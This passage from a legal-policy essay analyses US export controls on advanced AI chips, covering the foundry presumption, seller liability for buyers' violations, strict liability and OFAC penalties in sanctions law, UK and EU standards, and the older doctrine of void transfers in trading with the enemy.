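The chips also remained useful to Huawei after the orders stopped. According to the same committee, TechInsights found in October 2025 that critical components of the newer Ascend 910C came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix.

### How the foundry presumption works

BIS (2025) concluded that its red flags had not been enough. A chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order several chips below that number and have another company combine them in one package. Contracts sometimes prohibited foundries from examining customers' design files, and a foundry that could read the files might still struggle to judge a chip's performance.

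Under the January 2025 rule, BIS therefore presumes that a logic chip is a controlled chip for data centres if a foundry makes it with a process of "16/14 nanometres" or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern chips. The foundry needs a licence to send the chip anywhere the controls apply unless it overcomes this presumption. BIS no longer has to show that the foundry doubted its customer's description.

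Under the original rule, a foundry could overcome the presumption by showing that the designer was "approved" or "authorized". BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla. Authorized designers were companies based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, without a Chinese parent, that agreed to let the foundry report on them. The foundry had to complete a customer-checking form and send quarterly reports to BIS. A "yes" to a question on the form, such as whether anyone appeared to be overpaying, was a red flag until the foundry resolved it.

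Otherwise the foundry could rely on a certificate that the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry could issue the certificate itself if it packaged the chip outside China and the other restricted countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could issue it. Under the rule, the estimate for each piece of silicon is its area multiplied by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre.

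If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 300-square-millimetre piece of silicon would count as 27 billion transistors, below the limit. Two of them in one package would count as 54 billion, and the foundry would need a licence unless the designer had one of the two statuses. The customer's description of the chip does not affect the count. BIS chose these measures because a foundry knows its own process and can get the transistor count from the packager.

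This presumption concerns what the chip is, while the one about a data centre that refuses to answer concerns what the seller knows. So a foundry that honestly believed a false description would still need a licence. That makes the rule harder to evade by lying, but it also burdens designers that have done nothing suspicious, especially small ones in countries that BIS does not trust. Some lies could still go undetected, because an approved designer could resell its chips to Huawei.

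For a while in 2026, some people in Washington doubted that foundries were following the foundry rule. The administration had abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which Biden's officials issued in the same week as the foundry rule. In August, Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS whether it had found any diversion that resulted from foundries ignoring their rule, and asked it to make clear that the rule still applied (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that it did. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) had already moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

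The November 2026 rule tightened these controls and is likely to hurt Israeli designers. Because they cannot become authorized, Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

### Sugar, morphine and a shared purpose

A seller that breaks an export rule is liable for its own violation. A seller can also be criminally liable for the buyer's violation, within limits set by two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s.

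In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), prosecutors charged people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers in New York. The evidence suggested that some sellers knew what the goods were for, but the Supreme Court held that supplying a distiller did not make the sellers members of his conspiracy, because prosecutors had not shown that they knew a conspiracy existed. In the lower court, Judge Learned Hand had gone further, requiring proof that a seller had promoted the buyer's venture and had some stake in its success.

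In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a company in Buffalo sold morphine by mail to a doctor in a small town in South Carolina, who supplied it to addicts. The federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that convicted doctors were buying from it, and that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 this doctor was buying at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine. The company had encouraged large orders with discounts. The Supreme Court upheld its conviction for conspiracy.

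The Court distinguished morphine from sugar because morphine can obviously cause harm and the law restricts who may buy it. Sellers of restricted goods have more reason to notice an abnormal order. But the Court did not treat knowledge alone as sufficient. The jury could infer that the company shared the doctor's purpose because it kept selling him abnormal quantities for years and actively encouraged him to buy more.

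Advanced chips fall between the two. Most buyers use them lawfully, and a company in Texas can buy H100s without an export licence. Chips are closer to morphine when the seller knows they are going abroad, because export law then restricts who can buy them. A large order proves less than it did in 1943, because nobody can say how many chips an ordinary AI company needs. A distributor's sales methods could be better evidence. If the distributor told a Chinese customer how to divide an order among shell companies, a jury could easily infer that it shared the customer's purpose.

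### Suits by people who are harmed

Victims who want compensation from a supplier face similar limits. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that allows terrorism victims to sue accomplices. The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that liability requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that the companies had treated the group much like any other user.

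The Court left room for liability if a supplier provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying a terrorist group could amount to helping with an attack. It cited *Direct Sales* as an example. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers on standard terms would probably benefit from *Taamneh*, but one that assigned its engineers to help a known criminal group train a model to attack hospital networks probably would not.

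*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) involved a longer supply chain. Mexico alleged that American gun makers knew some dealers sold to traffickers but continued to supply them through distributors. A federal statute protects gun makers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that they had aided illegal sales. The Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this. Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the makers assisted, and their failure to supervise independent dealers was not enough. No similar statute protects chip designers, but they would rely on the same reasoning about accomplices. Knowing that smugglers obtain some fraction of its chips would not make Nvidia an accomplice to each act of smuggling.

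The allegations in *Cisco v. Doe* were much more specific. Members of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, alleged that Cisco had designed a surveillance system to help the authorities find them, and that officials tortured people the system identified. They pointed to marketing material in which Cisco allegedly promised to support the campaign against the movement. If these allegations were true, Cisco had done far more than sell ordinary equipment without checking the customer.

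The plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* lost in the Supreme Court on 23 June 2026 because they had no legal right to bring the claims. Six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover those who merely aid torture. Justices Jackson and Kagan agreed with the second result but rejected the majority's view that a statute's failure to mention aiding and abetting settles the matter.

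After *Cisco*, a foreign victim of a model trained on American chips would find it very hard to sue the supplier under international law, even if the supplier knew about the abuse. Congress could create a right to sue, as it did for terrorism victims. The Export Control Reform Act does not expressly let victims sue a seller that breaks its rules, and courts are now unlikely to add that right.

State tort law can also make a seller liable. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, a person is liable for supplying an object to somebody they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it in a way that creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk driver. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother in Missouri had begged a gun shop not to sell to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a pistol anyway, and she killed her father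 within hours. Missouri's Supreme Court allowed the mother's claim for negligent entrustment to proceed.

This tort does not require the seller to share the customer's purpose, so it is easier to prove than complicity. But the seller must have had reason to distrust this particular customer, and some states do not apply the doctrine to outright sales. It fits rented chips better than sold ones, because the owner of a rented machine can still take it back. It covers only physical injury, which excludes many of the harms people fear from AI, such as fraud or the theft of trade secrets.

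### Should sellers answer for foreseeable harm?

Some people want the law to go further and make a seller of computing power pay for any foreseeable harm that its customer causes. They argue that training a frontier model requires thousands of advanced chips, so a seller that supplies them makes a harmful model possible. One objection is that the customer, or somebody who later obtains the model, decides to do the harm. Another is that the customer might have rented chips from a different provider. This second objection weakens the claim against a seller of a few chips, but it has less force when few companies could have supplied a large training run.

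The argument's next premise, that the seller can foresee the harm, holds mainly for a seller with a specific warning, like the gun shop in Missouri. Anyone who sells enough chips can predict that some customers will misuse them, but gun makers could make the same prediction about guns, and in *Smith & Wesson* that did not make them accomplices. A provider may be able to tell that a tenant is training a large model without knowing whether the model will design medicines or weapons. A duty based on foreseeable harm in general would unfairly treat both kinds of tenant alike.

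Supporters also assume that the seller can prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Under the standard test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a drifting barge, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. A $10,000 customer check that could prevent a $1 billion loss is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than one in 100,000. But nobody can estimate such a probability for a given tenant, and the calculation must also include the lawful customers that a nervous seller would turn away. Still, a data-centre operator can suspend a tenant at little expense once it has a credible warning, while a chip seller cannot retrieve a server it has delivered.

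The last premise is the moral claim that a business that profits from a risk it could have reduced should share the loss. Courts are usually reluctant to accept this where another person chose to do the harm, because otherwise every supplier of electricity, office space or software might owe compensation. Defenders of the premise can answer that courts already make exceptions, holding people liable for entrusting dangerous things to dangerous users. Those exceptions support liability only for particular sellers in particular circumstances, not for everyone in the supply chain.

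The argument is therefore most convincing against an operator that ignores a specific warning about a tenant it could have cut off, and weak against the designer of a chip that passed through several owners. Making the designer pay as well might encourage it to build better tracking, but that is an argument for regulating the product regardless of what the designer knew about the tenant.

### What the distributor would have to have seen

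The first tenant alone does not take the Singapore data centre over the 12 million TPP limit. Assuming that the two tenancies count together, a new sale would need a licence under section 744.24 only if the distributor were also aware of a high probability that the Malaysian firm's chips serve a Chinese client.

The distributor could learn this without anyone admitting it. Engineers with a Beijing company's email addresses might specify how to configure the Malaysian firm's servers, or the Chinese client might pay the deposit. The distributor should then ask the operator whom the firm works for. A signed statement that the firm trains its own models might resolve the doubt if the firm has products and enough staff to develop them, but it should not if the firm has three employees and no products.

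The distributor's knowledge at the time of a sale determines whether that sale needed a licence. If it supplied the original 2,000 chips in 2025 with no reason to suspect the operator, a discovery in 2027 would not make the old sale unlawful under this test. But BIS also prohibits companies from servicing or upgrading an item when they know that somebody has violated the rules in connection with it, so repairing the servers after the discovery could be a new violation.

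To convict the distributor of conspiring with the operator, prosecutors would need evidence of a shared purpose. An email advising the operator to leave the Chinese client's name out of the contract would be strong evidence, but a large order at the normal price would not.

A victim suing the distributor for negligent entrustment would instead have to prove that it had a warning about dangerous conduct, such as a report that the Malaysian firm was using its chips to attack hospital networks. The firm's Chinese client matters for export control but does not suggest that the firm is likely to injure anyone, and a warning about dangerous conduct would matter just as much if every tenant in the building were American.

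## Liability without fault in sanctions and export law

BIS can fine a distributor that ships a server to a company on the Entity List without a licence, even if the distributor checked the buyer's name and found nothing. This is strict liability, which means a person is liable for a forbidden act whether or not they knew of it or were careless. It is the usual standard for civil penalties in US export and sanctions law, although some rules, such as section 744.24, require knowledge. Criminal punishment requires a wilful breach.

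### Three signal generators for Iran Air

In August 1985 Iran Air ordered three signal generators, which engineers use to test aircraft communications equipment, from a German company, Fluke Germany. The purchase order specified delivery to Frankfurt airport "for reforwarding to Tehran". Fluke Germany obtained the generators from the American manufacturer through a Dutch affiliate. Earlier invoices in the chain carried a notice that the goods were licensed only for Germany, but Iran Air's invoice did not. The airline shipped the generators to Iran without the US licence it needed.

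The Commerce Department brought a case against Iran Air five years later. Its administrative law judge dismissed the charge because nobody had shown that the airline knowingly broke the law. The Under Secretary overruled him, imposed the maximum $100,000 penalty and suspended the airline's export privileges. Iran Air appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg accepted the Commerce Department's view that it could penalise an unwitting violation. The statute then in force set one criminal punishment for knowing violations and a heavier one for wilful violations, but its separate provision on civil penalties did not mention state of mind. Commerce had also deleted the word "knowingly" from the relevant regulation in 1980.

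The court nevertheless set the penalty aside. An agency must justify the amount of a fine even when it doesn't have to prove fault, and the Under Secretary had not explained why an inadvertent mistake deserved the maximum. The court also noted that Commerce had apparently taken no action against the Fluke companies, although Fluke Germany had a purchase order that named Tehran.

Judge Silberman also warned, using an example from banking, that an agency cannot impose strict liability without a legal basis. In the 1980s the Treasury collected $16 million in penalties from 38 banking organisations, many of which had apparently overlooked a change in the reporting rules. The Bank Secrecy Act then allowed penalties only for wilful violations, so he concluded that the Treasury had imposed them improperly.

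The *Iran Air* court relied partly on deference to Commerce's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024 but left earlier decisions standing. The D.C. Circuit had already applied *Iran Air* to the current statute, the Export Control Reform Act, in a 2022 case in which FedEx argued that it could not "aid and abet" a customer's export violation without knowing about it. JD Supra's *FedEx held liable for act done* explains that the court pointed to Congress's decision to let Commerce set civil penalties according to the violator's culpability. FedEx lost, but it had to show that Commerce had clearly departed from the statute, which is harder than showing a misreading.

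Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which similarly distinguishes between civil and criminal penalties. Under a sanctions regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, OFAC may impose a civil penalty on anyone who violates a prohibition. Wilful violators can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

### One sale, several standards

Suppose an American server maker sells 40 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data-centre company in Singapore for $10 million. The seller's ignorance would be a defence to some violations but not others.

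| What is wrong with the sale | Rule | Does it matter what the seller knew? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller has no licence for Singapore | BIS's country requirement of November 2026 | No |
| The buyer is on the Entity List | BIS's Entity List rules | No |
| Blocked persons own half of the buyer | OFAC's blocking rules | No |
| The site will provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted-country companies | Section 744.24 | Yes: "knowledge" |
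| The buyer intends to send the servers on to Iran | OFAC's Iran rules on sales through third countries | Yes: "knowledge or reason to know" |

This division makes some sense, because a seller can search a list for a name in minutes but has no comparable way to discover what a tenant will do with a chip next year. It makes less sense for hidden ownership. If a blocked person holds half of the buyer through a nominee, the seller may be liable even if a careful search would not have revealed the holding.

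Even under strict liability, the government must still prove some facts. If an unlisted company buys servers and later decides to resell them to a listed one, the original seller can argue that the listed company had no part in the first sale. BIS would have to show that the listed company was the real purchaser or end user from the start, but not that the seller knew this.

### OFAC's penalty table

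The size of a sanctions penalty depends mainly on whether the case was "egregious" and whether the company reported itself. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) define an egregious case as a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. OFAC gives most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly and whether its managers were aware of the conduct, but it also considers the harm to the sanctions programme and the company's size and experience.

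The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the dollar figure, which agencies normally update every January. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that agencies did not update it in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the October 2025 price index.

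If blocked persons owned half of the Singapore buyer, the $10 million sale would carry the base penalties below. The last column shows the penalties if the seller ships and invoices the 40 servers separately, at $250,000 each.

| Type of case | How OFAC sets the base penalty | One transaction of $10 million | Forty transactions of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-reported | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 | $188,850 | $5,000,000 |
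| Not egregious, not self-reported | An amount from a schedule, up to $377,700 | $377,700 | $15,108,000 |
| Egregious, self-reported | Half the statutory maximum | $10,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Egregious, not self-reported | The statutory maximum | $20,000,000 | $20,000,000 |

Although the seller's state of mind has little bearing on whether it is liable, a finding of recklessness could raise the penalty in an unreported case involving a single transaction from $377,700 to $20 million, about 53 times as much.

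The number of invoices matters almost as much in non-egregious cases, because the limits apply to each violation. Forty honest mistakes that OFAC discovers have a higher base penalty than 40 reckless ones that the seller reports. This is hard to justify, since the same servers reach the same buyer either way. OFAC can correct for this when it adjusts the base amount, but the guidelines do not require the correction.

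If the buyer were on the Entity List instead, BIS would handle the case. Its penalty table is similar, but since September 2024 its base penalties for non-egregious cases have depended on the transaction value alone. For the $10 million sale, the base penalty could be up to $5 million if the seller reported itself and up to $10 million if it did not, regardless of the number of invoices.

### How OFAC softens strict liability

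Instead of imposing a penalty, OFAC can close a case without action, send a cautionary letter, or issue a formal finding of violation. It announced 14 settlements or penalties in 2025 and five more in 2026 before Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) went to press. Most companies that unknowingly deal with a blocked party will therefore never appear in a public case.

A company's compliance programme affects both how OFAC chooses to respond to a violation and the size of any fine. A programme suited to the company's risks helps to show that the violation was an honest mistake, while the lack of one can suggest recklessness. OFAC also generally takes up to 25 percent off the base penalty for a first violation in five years, and another 25 to 40 percent if the company did not report itself but cooperated substantially. If OFAC subtracted both reductions at their highest rates from a $20 million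 base penalty in an egregious case, the fine would be $7 million.

To get the discount for self-reporting, the company must notify OFAC before any government agency discovers the violation, or at the same time. It gets no discount if its report is misleading or materially incomplete, or if an employee made it without senior management's approval. It also loses the discount if someone else is required to report the same transaction and does, because OFAC reasons that it would have learned of the violation anyway. If a bank blocked the Singapore buyer's payment and told OFAC, the server maker would not qualify even if it had written to OFAC first.

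In February 2026 OFAC opened an online portal for voluntary self-disclosures. OFAC generally expects a detailed report within 180 days of the first notice, according to Orrick's *OFAC launches voluntary self-disclosure portal for potential sanctions violations* (2026). A seller can therefore report a suspicious sale before working out exactly what happened.

OFAC can impose severe penalties on a company it considers blameworthy. In 2025 it fined GVA Capital $215,988,868. The San Francisco investment firm had managed money for a blocked Russian businessman, and JD Supra's *OFAC Launches New Voluntary Self-Disclosure Portal* notes that the violations were egregious and that the firm had not reported them. OFAC can also fine a company up to $73,011 for failing to keep the required records, even if the underlying sales were lawful.

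All this makes strict liability milder in practice, but it leaves the seller dependent on officials' judgment. A careful seller may get a cautionary letter but has no right to one. Courts rarely review how OFAC uses this discretion. According to *OFAC civil penalty Epsilon Electronics Inc. (1 of 2 2014)*, only two companies, Epsilon and Exxon, challenged OFAC enforcement actions in court between 2006 and 2020. Both obtained at least part of what they wanted.

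### Epsilon and the Dubai distributor

Epsilon, a Californian wholesaler of car stereos, sent 39 shipments worth about $3.4 million to Asra International, a Dubai distributor, between 2008 and 2012. Asra's website described its success in the Iranian market and listed only dealers in Iran. Epsilon had copied photographs from that website into a gallery labelled "Iran" on its own site. OFAC fined Epsilon $4,073,000.

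Epsilon argued that OFAC had not proved that any of these goods reached Iran. In *Epsilon Electronics, Inc. v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that OFAC did not need to prove this, because the violation was complete when Epsilon shipped the goods with reason to know that Asra specifically intended them for Iran. The court compared this to saying that you have sent your brother a birthday card even if it hasn't arrived yet. On that reading, a server maker could be liable for shipping servers bound for Iran even if customs officers in Dubai seized them.

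Nobody in the case claimed that the Iran rule imposed strict liability. But its "reason to know" standard is stricter for sellers than the EAR's "knowledge" standard, which requires at least an awareness that the relevant fact is highly probable. To show reason to know, OFAC can rely on public information, such as a customer's website, that the seller should have connected with the sale. A chip seller that never looked at its customer's website might have no "knowledge" under the EAR but still violate the Iran rule.

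The court upheld OFAC's findings on the first 34 shipments but not on the last five. By the time of those five, Asra's manager was emailing Epsilon about a shop he planned to open in Dubai, and the emails suggested the goods were for that shop. OFAC may have thought the emails were a cover story, since they were all sent after its first subpoena. But OFAC never explained this in its decision, and the court would not supply the explanation for it.

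The five shipments were worth $35,629 in total, and two were worth little more than $100 each. OFAC had warned Epsilon about trade with Iran shortly before these shipments. It set a base penalty of $1.25 million for them because it considered them egregious and the maximum was then at least $250,000 per violation. The court doubted that OFAC would have chosen the same penalty for the other 34 shipments without these five, so it told OFAC to reconsider the whole amount.

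Epsilon eventually settled with OFAC for $1.5 million, according to Orrick's *OFAC reaches $1.5 million settlement with electronics company* (2018). OFAC counted the company's lack of a compliance programme against it. It gave Epsilon credit for being a small business, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Epsilon vs OFAC third party risks reason to know*. The lawsuit cut the penalty by almost two-thirds, but it took four years and did not clear Epsilon of the first 34 shipments.

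### Exxon and the meaning of a signature

Exxon disputed the meaning of the law rather than the facts. In April 2014 the Treasury blocked Igor Sechin, the head of the Russian oil company Rosneft, but not Rosneft itself. The following month Exxon made eight agreements with Rosneft, which Sechin signed on Rosneft's behalf. OFAC decided that Sechin's signature was a service Exxon had received from a blocked person, and fined Exxon $2 million.

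In *Exxon Mobil Corporation et al v. Mnuchin et al* (2019), the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas cancelled the penalty because Exxon had not had fair notice that the agreements were unlawful. Due process requires an agency to make its interpretation of a rule reasonably clear before it punishes anyone for disregarding it. The sanctions regulations banned the "receipt" of services from a blocked person but did not say when a company receives a service from someone who signs an agreement on another company's behalf. White House officials had also said they were targeting Sechin's personal assets, not the businesses he managed.

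OFAC had warned in 2013 about contracts signed by a blocked government minister, but that guidance concerned Burma, and OFAC had cautioned that its programmes could differ. It published clear guidance on such contracts under the Russian sanctions in August 2014, three months after Exxon signed. The court treated the later clarification as some evidence that the earlier text had been unclear.

OFAC also argued that Exxon could have asked. The judge agreed that the failure to ask counted against Exxon, but held that OFAC still had the duty to give notice. A company that proceeds without asking therefore takes a risk, even if its reading of the regulation is reasonable.

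Data-centre operators could use a fair-notice defence where the November 2026 rule is unclear. If BIS fined the Singapore operator for exceeding 12 million TPP, but the total passed that figure only because BIS combined two unrelated tenants, the operator could argue that the regulation did not make clear that they would be counted together. That argument will be weaker once BIS publishes an answer on how to count unrelated tenants. The defence does not help a seller that understood the law but didn't know who its buyer was.

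### The British and European standards

Britain adopted strict civil liability for financial sanctions on 15 June 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before then, the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) had to show that a person knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules. OFSI must still prove that a breach occurred, and the old test remains for criminal prosecutions. The maximum civil penalty is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater. Since October 2024 a separate office has also been able to impose civil penalties without proof of fault for some breaches of trade sanctions.

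OFSI has imposed few large fines since the change. In 2024 it fined Integral Concierge Services, a small property-services company, £15,000. In March 2025 it fined the former Moscow office of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills £465,000 over payments to Russian banks. The office made those payments in May 2022, before the change, so OFSI still had to satisfy the old test.

A £160,000 penalty against Bank of Scotland in January 2026 illustrates the new standard better. A sanctioned former Russian official had opened an account with a British passport that spelled his name differently from the sanctions list, and the bank's software did not match the two. OFSI halved the penalty because the bank had reported the breach. A chip seller that relies on automatic name checks could make the same mistake with a Chinese company, whose name may have several English versions.

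In February 2026 OFSI revised its penalty discounts. CMS's *OFSI unveils enhanced UK sanctions enforcement guidance* lists up to 30 percent for disclosure and cooperation, 20 percent for settling, and up to 20 percent for an early account of what happened. Together these can reduce a penalty by 70 percent, according to Ropes & Gray's *OFSI updates transparency incentives and strategic focus in sanctions enforcement* (2026). Like OFAC, OFSI combines strict liability with large discounts for companies that help enforce the rules.

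Under the European Union's main sanctions regulations, people are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would break the rules. An EU seller deceived by a convincing front company would therefore have a complete defence, while an American seller could only ask for leniency.

EU criminal law, however, can be harsher than American law on careless sellers. Directive 2024/1226 requires member states to treat intentional breaches of EU sanctions as crimes. They must also criminalise breaches committed through serious negligence if these involve military goods or dual-use goods, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. The EU's dual-use list now includes some advanced computing chips. For the main offences, member states must set maximum fines for companies of at least 5 percent of worldwide turnover or €40 million.

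A European distributor that ignored obvious signs that its chips were going to Russia could therefore be guilty of a crime, even if prosecutors could not prove it knew. An American distributor in the same position would face only a civil penalty unless it acted wilfully. The directive covers only EU sanctions, so it would not apply to a sale that broke US controls on China but not EU sanctions.

### The economic case for strict liability

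Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made the best-known case for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He distinguished between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A negligence rule can make a seller check each buyer properly. But a seller that has done so pays nothing if harm still occurs, so it has no reason to consider the remaining risk when it decides how many sales to make. Under strict liability, the seller pays for that harm too, so it may decide that some sales are not worth making even after a careful check.

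Suppose a server maker would make a $400,000 profit on a sale to a new reseller, with a 2 percent chance that the servers will reach a barred military user and do $50 million of harm. A $20,000 check would reduce the chance to 1 percent. The check is worthwhile because it reduces the expected harm from $1 million to $500,000. But the remaining $500,000 is more than the seller's profit, so society would be better off without the sale unless the reseller gains enough to make up the difference.

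Under a negligence rule, the seller pays for the check, makes the sale and keeps $380,000. If it were strictly liable for the full $50 million, it would expect to lose $120,000 and would refuse the sale. This reduction in sales matters for chips because some intermediaries remain risky however many questions a seller asks.

Strict liability also removes the incentive to avoid asking questions that a knowledge rule can create, because a seller who didn't ask is still liable. The government does not have to prove what someone in another country was thinking or decide how much checking was enough.

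Shavell's result depends on the seller paying an amount equal to the harm, but OFAC's penalties are not matched to the harm. If the server maker sold to a blocked buyer in one transaction, and OFAC judged the case not to be egregious, the base penalty would be $377,700. Reducing the chance of that penalty from 2 to 1 percent would lower the seller's expected penalty by only $3,777, much less than the check costs. If OFAC would treat a seller that skipped the check as reckless, the penalty could be $20 million, and the check would be well worth its cost.

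In this example, the extra penalty for fault makes the seller careful. Once it has made the check, it will go ahead with the sale because its expected penalty is so small. American sanctions law therefore works more like a negligence rule than its formal standard suggests, and it probably does little to discourage risky sales by careful sellers. The chance that OFAC never discovers the violation weakens the incentive further.

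### Innocent sellers, refused customers and small firms

The main moral objection to strict liability is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. A seller deceived by forged documents is in one sense the buyer's victim. Defenders reply that a civil penalty is closer to a cost of doing business than to a criminal conviction, and that a company that chooses to sell restricted goods accepts the risk. This reply is persuasive for modest fines, but less so when a penalty is many times the seller's profit or when publicity drives away the seller's customers and banks.

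A high penalty can also make sellers refuse lawful customers. In the example above, 99 of every 100 resellers that passed the check would be honest, but a seller facing a $50 million liability would refuse all 100. If the true harm were $5 million, the expected harm from each sale would be $50,000, and refusing would waste most of the $400,000 profit and anything the buyers would have gained. Nobody can measure the harm from one diverted shipment of chips well enough to know which figure is closer. If the penalty were set too high, much of the harm would fall on new companies in countries with a reputation for smuggling.

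Small firms create the opposite problem, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Shavell examined this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the seller in the example had only $1.5 million in assets, it would treat the $50 million liability as a $1.5 million one. Under strict liability, the check would reduce its expected loss by $15,000, less than the $20,000 cost, so it would skip the check. Under a negligence rule, the check would free it from a 2 percent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $30,000, so it would make the check.

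A shell company set up for a few shipments has even less to lose, and neither rule will make it careful. Governments could require resellers of advanced chips to post a bond or carry insurance. They could also make the reseller's larger supplier share the liability, which would give the supplier a reason to choose resellers that can pay.

Another option is to keep strict liability but give a complete defence to a seller that carries out a specified set of checks. This would protect honest sellers and make the cost of compliance easier to predict, much as BIS's abandoned 2004 proposal would have done for companies that reported red flags. But a seller with a guaranteed defence has no reason to do more than the listed checks, and smugglers can read the list and arrange their purchases to pass them.

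## Void transfers: from wartime trade to blocked property

Wartime law and modern sanctions law can void a sale as well as penalize the seller. A fine alone, however large, leaves the buyer owning what it bought. If the sale is void, no court that applies the rule will treat the buyer as the owner, even if the buyer has paid in full and holds the goods.

### Void, voidable and unenforceable

A void transaction has no legal effect from the start. A thief who sells a stolen car passes no ownership, and nobody has to ask a court to cancel the sale. A voidable transaction is valid until somebody entitled to object sets it aside. A buyer who pays for a car with a cheque that bounces owns the car until the seller cancels the sale. An unenforceable contract is valid in form, but a court will not make either side perform it. A spoken agreement to sell a house is the usual example, because the law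 requires such contracts to be in writing. If the parties carry it out anyway, the sale stands.

The difference between void and voidable matters most when the goods reach a third person. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law of nearly every American state, an honest buyer can keep the car if the seller got it with a bad cheque, but has to give it back if the seller stole it.

Suppose a blocked person, without an OFAC licence, sells an investor $1 million of shares that a New York broker holds. A fine alone would let the investor keep the shares, and if they doubled in value the investor might consider the fine worth paying. If the transfer is void, the broker may not put the shares in the investor's name, and no American court will order anyone to hand them over. The investor has no right to the shares even if it didn't know who the seller was.

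### Trade with the enemy

Judges developed this rule in wartime. In *The Hoop* (1799), British merchants had bought goods in Holland, then at war with Britain, and shipped them in a neutral vessel. Customs officials in Glasgow had told the merchants they no longer needed a royal licence. Sir William Scott, judge of the English admiralty court, confiscated the goods anyway, because only the Crown could permit trade with an enemy.

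American judges adopted the rule during the War of 1812. *The Alexander* (1813), in the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Massachusetts, concerned a voyage to England made with full knowledge of the war. The ship loaded British manufactures there almost a year after war was declared and was captured on its way home. The court followed *The Hoop* and held that trading with the enemy exposed the property to confiscation.

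Confiscation worked only if somebody captured the ship, but courts could refuse to enforce the contracts behind the trade even when nobody had. The leading American case is *Griswold v. Waddington* (1819). Two New York merchants had traded bills and cash during 1814 with Henry Waddington, a merchant in London. One of them had crossed the Atlantic in 1813, listed as a ship's steward, and visited Waddington's office. After the war they sued Waddington's brother in New York for the unpaid balance, arguing that the brothers were partners.

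New York's highest court rejected the claim. Chancellor James Kent, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that a declaration of war makes every citizen of one country the enemy of every citizen of the other. Private trade between them would contradict the public decision to fight, so a court could not help a citizen profit from such trade. Kent made exceptions for ransom contracts, which arise from the war itself, and for government-licensed trade. In *Scholefield v. Eichelberger* (1833), the Supreme Court said the only recognised exception was a state's permission to its own citizens, though it left open whether a stranded traveller might make a binding contract for necessities.

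In the English cases that Kent reviewed, a good excuse did little to help traders. An Englishman named Escott lost goods that he had owned in Spain before the war and was only trying to bring home. Importers of French wine lost a cargo although revenue officers in Ireland had openly allowed the trade and the Irish legislature had taxed it. Other merchants had loaded corn for France in December 1792, in peacetime. Their ship sailed eight days after France declared war and two days before the king told Parliament, and the court still upheld the seizure.

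In *Griswold*, "void" meant that the court would not help either side. The New Yorkers could not collect their money, and the Waddingtons benefited although Henry had taken part in the same trade. A merchant who had insisted on advance payment would have lost nothing. The rule therefore discouraged giving the enemy credit more than trading with the enemy for cash.

The ban on trading with the enemy could also decide who owned goods, as in *United States v. Grossmayer* (1869), a case from the American Civil War. Einstein, a merchant in Georgia, owed money to Grossmayer in New York. Grossmayer asked him, through a messenger who crossed the lines, to buy cotton with the money and hold it until the war ended. Union forces captured the cotton in Savannah, and the government sold it. When Grossmayer claimed the proceeds, the Supreme Court held that the cotton had never become his, because Einstein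 could not lawfully act as Grossmayer's agent in wartime and Grossmayer's later approval could not make the purchase lawful.

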